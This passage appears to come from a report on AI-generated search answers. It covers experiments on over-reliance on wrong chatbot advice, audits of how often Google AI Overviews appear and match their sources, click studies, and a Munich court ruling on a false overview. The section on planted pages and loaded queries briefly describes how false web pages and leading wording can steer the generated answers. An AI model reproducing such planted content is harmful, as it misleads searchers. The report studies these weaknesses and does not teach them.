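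The bonus and feedback raised accuracy among people with a wrong chatbot, but raised it more among people without one, so the accuracy lost to a wrong chatbot grew from about 12 points to about 19. The size of that increase is uncertain because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot, but it makes sense that people who try harder have more to lose from bad advice. With the bonus and feedback, a chatbot that was right half the time no longer improved overall accuracy.

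The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues used money alone. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by abstaining. Study 2 explained the rule once, while Studies 3 and 4 repeated it with every question. Among participants with AI, it had these effects:

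| | Abstained, no money at stake | Abstained, money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

When participants could choose whether to ask for advice, those with money at stake asked slightly less often, on 4.9 questions versus 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 versus 5.3 in Study 3. This probably explains part of the gain in accuracy. Because the advice was almost always wrong, these studies can't show whether the money also made people better at recognising good advice.

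Under this rule, answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same penalty for language models, with the threshold t set at 0.5. In Study 3, participants without AI would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, and those with AI about 36 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

The researchers had predicted that money would make people abstain more, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The weakening did not appear in any of the three studies. In Study 3, for example, money raised abstention by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that money and AI act largely independently. That is true in percentage points, but in relative terms money more than quadrupled abstention with AI, from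 1.7% to 7.8%, and raised it by less than a third without AI.

Money alone added 5 to 7 points of accuracy, while money and feedback together added about 15 when Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but feedback probably accounts for some of the difference. Participants learned from it, question by question, that following the chatbot could cost them money. People seldom get such feedback when they use chatbots outside a laboratory.

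The other measures have weaker support. Removing the 30-second limit did not reduce the share of wrong answers that people followed. Compared with a warm tone, a neutral one roughly halved the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", were more accurate when Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong, though nobody has shown that teaching people the terms would help. All 199 participants in that experiment had access to web search, so the experiment did not measure how much being able to check answers reduces over-reliance.

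## Generated answers at the top of search results, 2024–2026

Google puts an AI Overview above its links whether or not the searcher wanted one, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. Audits published in 2026 differ widely on how often overviews agree with the pages they cite. In a randomised experiment, overviews cut visits to other websites by 38%. Overviews may still reduce the number of errors people believe, depending on what people would have read instead.

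### From query to overview

Google's software determines whether to show an overview, retrieves pages, writes the text and attaches links. Each step can introduce an error. Google explains the process only in outline, in documents quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

Google says it shows an overview when one would add something to the ordinary results and when its systems have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It limits overviews on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but doesn't publish the thresholds or a list of topics. It could mistakenly show an overview for a question that has no good answer on the web.

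A custom version of Gemini then works with Google's ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The risk at this step is that the model draws on a bad source. In May 2024, soon after overviews launched in the United States, one of them recommended mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an eleven-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The overview matched its source, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. A list of links could have led readers to the same joke, but they would have seen it on a forum, among other people's replies.

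The model can also distort a good source. One overview in Xu and colleagues' sample described Artemis II, NASA's crewed mission of April 2026, as orbiting the Moon. According to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Finally, a link can lead to a page that doesn't support the statement beside it. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, describe a parent's question about a child who had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did. In this audit of health questions, 9% of overviews had no links at all, and the share was 18% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk.

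### How often overviews appear

Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 searches from Google's public list of trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Only 13.7% produced a generated overview, but more than half of the queries were about sport, and many were just a name or a couple of words. Queries phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. The rate was 84% for questions beginning with "how" and 48% for "who". By subject, the rate was 40% for science, 27% for health and 7.5% for politics.

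Other studies used different searches and got very different rates. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a user panel's browsing in 2025. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded searches by US volunteers who had installed a browser extension.

| Searches | Period | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending queries (Xu and colleagues) | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
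| Questions among those queries | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Users' own searches (*Investigating Click Behaviors*) | 2025 | 18% |
| Users' own searches (Agarwal and Sen) | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Health questions (Agnoli and colleagues) | September 2026 | 96.4% |

People's own searches are the best guide to everyday exposure, and generated answers appeared in them more than twice as often in early 2026 as in 2025. The two groups of users differed, which may account for some of the rise. But Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, also found that overviews expanded rapidly, from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, and that the share of Covid queries that produced one rose from 1% to over 66%.

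People looking for facts or scientific explanations will see more overviews than the 13.7% average suggests, because they tend to ask questions. Xu and colleagues add that someone who types a full question may know less about the subject than someone who types keywords. If so, overviews appear more often for people who are less able to spot mistakes in them.

### Ninety-eight thousand claims

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the text of every page its overview cited.

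| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (one page gives 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Not found | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

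The model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled claims. The step that split overviews into claims missed about one fact in six.

About 4.1% of claims conflicted with at least one cited page. The average overview contained 13 claims, so there was roughly one conflict for every two overviews. The problems were also concentrated in certain overviews. If the 11% of claims that lacked consistent support had been scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have had none. Instead, 42% of overviews had none, while in nearly 3% more than half the claims had a problem.

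As in the 2023 audit, unsupported claims may be true, and the one about Coachella tickets may simply be missing from the cited pages. The 7.0% also includes failures of the audit, because Xu and colleagues did not fetch pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the total of 11% would fall to about 5.3%.

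An overview could give the right temperature for a weather search, but the cited page had changed by the time the researchers fetched it, often hours or days later. For this reason, fewer than half the claims in the climate category, which consisted mostly of weather searches, matched their sources.

A claim supported by its source can still be false, as was the recipe that added glue to pizza sauce. When cited pages disagree, the overview may have followed the correct one.

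### Why two audits disagree about health

Xu and colleagues' audit found that 94.8% of health claims were supported, one of the best results for any subject. Agnoli and colleagues found that only 56.7% of cited statements in health overviews were supported, and that 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

Some of the gap comes from the questions each study used. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and half were longer than 31 words. A web page is less likely to address a long description of one person's symptoms than it is to address a popular search.

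Agnoli and colleagues also divided each overview into larger pieces, about seven statements compared with Xu and colleagues' 13 claims, so one unsupported detail could make more of the text count as unsupported. Their software also tended to be too strict. When it disagreed with human reviewers, the reviewers had usually found support that the software had missed. The 56.7% estimate corrects for this, but it is based on a check of only 100 statements.

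HealthBench also includes marking schemes written by doctors. Answers gain points for correct advice and lose them for dangerous advice, such as doubling a dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. With GPT-4.1 as the marker, the overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. An overview can lose accuracy points by leaving something out or sounding too certain, so the accuracy score is not the share of statements that were true. The test may also disadvantage overviews because they average 283 words and are written without first getting more information from the patient.

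For some questions, the doctors had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the text. Checking a health overview against its sources may therefore fail to reveal an error or a missing warning, because the sources may have the same flaw.

### Better sources than what?

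Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible websites than Google's first page of results did. Aral and colleagues, however, had found that AI search displays significantly more low-credibility sources than traditional search.

Xu and colleagues scored each site from 0 to 1 by combining the ratings of experts and ordinary users. Reuters scores 1.000, for example, and Facebook 0.407. Their result depends on how far down the page a person reads:

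| Ordinary results included | Sites cited in overviews | Sites in ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Half of the links on the first page of search results led to social media, video and similar sites, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Most of the first-page links to such sites were evidently low on the page, where few people look. Someone who would have opened one of the top three results got slightly worse sources from the overview.

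Xu and colleagues suggest that Aral and colleagues got a different answer because they sorted sites into broad categories instead of scoring them individually. But when Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, the database that Aral and colleagues had used, overviews still scored higher than ordinary results. The choice of queries, the dates and the number of ordinary results in the comparison are more likely explanations.

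Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five results, and their findings are consistent with the table. Overviews left out more than half of those results. They cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and hospitals and public bodies such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often. Their sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility. These measures include whether a page names its author and gives a date, but a page that does both can still be wrong.

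Xu and colleagues found little connection between the credibility of the sites that overviews cited and the share of claims those sites supported, so citing more credible sites would not necessarily make overviews more faithful to their sources.

### The news audits of 2025

In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

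In a narrower test that March, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had given eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, often without indicating any uncertainty.

Both audits are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested chatbots rather than AI Overviews and the models behind those chatbots are out of date. They also lacked a human baseline. Nobody asked journalists to answer the same news questions under the same rules, so it is hard to judge how bad 45% is. People make such mistakes too, as the press coverage of the BMJ Open health audit showed.

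That objection applies less to the Tow Center's result, because its researchers chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first three results. The new tools were therefore worse at this task than the search technology they were meant to replace.

### What readers click

If readers opened the cited pages, they could catch some of these errors. *Investigating Click Behaviors* found that users very rarely clicked the sources cited in an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The searches that produce overviews differ from those that don't, so this comparison can't show that overviews caused the lower rate.

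Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment that can. In January and February 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer, and followed each of them for up to two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the browser extension hid every overview and moved the links up to fill the space. More than 95% of participants either noticed no change or weren't sure. The table covers searches for which Google had produced an overview:

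| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an overview, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. According to PPC Land, the reduction is 39.8% in a revision dated June 2026.

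Clicks are an imperfect measure of whether people check an answer. Even with overviews hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a visit to another site, and a person can open one page and believe it without checking it. But a page usually shows who wrote it and when, and may include a qualification that the overview left out. In a later account for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

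People who lost their overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. That may be too harsh, since their survey did not test whether people had found the right answer, so it also can't show whether overviews left anyone misinformed. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment with unrequested advice gives some cause for concern.

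### When search integration reduces errors: an invented example

How many errors people believe depends on how often they see generated answers, how often those answers are wrong, how often the wrong ones go unchecked, and what the generated answers replace. The figures in this example are invented.

A group of people ask 1,000 questions. At first they put 100 of them to a chatbot that can't search. It gets 25% wrong, and they leave 60% of those errors unchecked, so they believe 15 wrong answers. They look up the other 900 in ordinary search results. The page they read is wrong 10% of the time, and they leave half of those errors unchecked, so they believe another 45 wrong answers, for a total of 60.

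Then the search engine introduces overviews, and the group takes all its questions there. Every question that used to go to the chatbot now gets an overview, and so do some of the others. Assuming that a check always exposes an error:

errors believed = overview questions × error rate × share unchecked + other questions × 0.10 × 0.50

| Questions with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Errors left unchecked | Errors believed |
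|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting point) | – | – | 60 |
| 100 | 8% | 80% | 51.4 |
| 400 | 8% | 80% | 55.6 |
| 400 | 8% | 95% | 60.4 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 80% | 64 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 95% | 47.5 |

With 8% of overviews wrong and 80% of those errors unchecked, people believe 6.4 errors per 100 overviews, compared with 15 for the chatbot and 5 for ordinary results. Overviews therefore help when they replace the chatbot but do harm when they replace ordinary results. Once they appear on more than about 714 of the 1,000 questions, the harm outweighs the benefit.

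Less checking can also lead people to believe more errors than at the start, as the two rows with 400 overviews show. But if only 5% of overviews are wrong, people believe fewer errors than at the start, even when every question gets an overview and hardly anyone checks.

Overviews appeared on 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and Oumi's tests suggest that about 10% of overviews are wrong. Nobody has measured how many false things people come to believe from ordinary search results, so it isn't possible to say whether overviews have made searchers better or worse informed overall. The effect probably varies by subject, because errors are more likely on obscure ones.

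### Planted pages and loaded queries

The glue recipe was a joke that wasn't meant to influence Google's answers. But someone can mislead readers deliberately by publishing a false page and waiting for the software to retrieve it, which worked for the bixonimania papers and some self-published blog posts. This should be easiest on obscure subjects, because there are few other pages to outweigh the false one.

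One defence is for Google to retrieve less from sites where anyone can post, though this would not stop someone who sets up a respectable-looking website. After the glue incident, Google said it had limited its use of material from such sites in answers that could give misleading advice. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 11% of the citations in health overviews went to social media and similar sites, compared with 27% of the links on the first page of results.

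The wording of a query can also make an overview more likely to support a false claim. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam tested this in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026). They chose the theories that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather, and that "15-minute cities", a planning idea that puts shops and services within a short walk of home, are a plot to control residents. For a week in January 2026 they ran neutral searches and searches in believers' language, such as "15 minute city segregation".

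Most overviews for the believers' searches rejected the theories, though often by saying little more than that they were misinformation. The older theory, about aircraft trails, caused few problems, but 12.5% of overviews on 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google had faced criticism over aircraft trails in 2015 and had demoted the worst results, which may explain the difference.

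The researchers publish a fairly mild example, which describes critics of smart cities as focusing on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some readers would call that a fair summary of a real objection, so the 12.5% depends partly on where the researchers set the threshold. The ordinary results for the believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

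A Google spokesperson replied that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that, like traditional search, they "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That aim is reasonable for a list of links but a weakness in a written answer, because the reply to a loaded question may accept its premise.

### The Munich ruling

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The generated overview began with "Yes", followed by accusations that the publisher used dubious business practices, including luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. The first cited source was a law firm's page that warned about a different company and did not mention the publisher.

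The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google on 2 February. Eight days later a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of the interim injunction the two companies had requested. The judgment, LG München I (2026), bars Google from repeating the main accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

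Under German law, a search engine that merely helps people find other people's pages generally has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule should cover overviews, since they summarise third-party content. It also pointed to negative customer reviews of the publisher.

The court disagreed, mainly because the overview contained accusations that none of the linked pages had made. Google's AI had written them in its own words and arranged them under its own headings, and only Google could influence how that AI worked. The court added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and that people don't need overviews to search the web. If Google were not responsible, the victims would have nobody to sue, because no other website had made the false statement. The court left open whether Google is liable before it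 receives a complaint, since it had received one here.

Google's lawyers also argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information. The court replied that an overview reads as a complete answer and gives no hint that it may be unreliable, so readers normally have no reason to check it. It compared these readers to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. It added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

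In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the false statement ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Another German court, in Berlin, soon took a different view of how users read AI-generated search results. On 1 June it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over such results. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), it reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other websites. The two rulings don't directly conflict because the cases involved different areas of law.

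Both views may be partly right, since people can know that an overview is a summary and still not open the pages it summarises. The click studies favour the Munich court's view of what readers do, regardless of what readers understand.

Google told Xpert.Digital, for *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), that it disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal. It said the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how overviews work in general. The ruling protects companies from false statements about themselves. Even if it stands, it does not give a legal claim to readers who act on a wrong answer about medicine or science.
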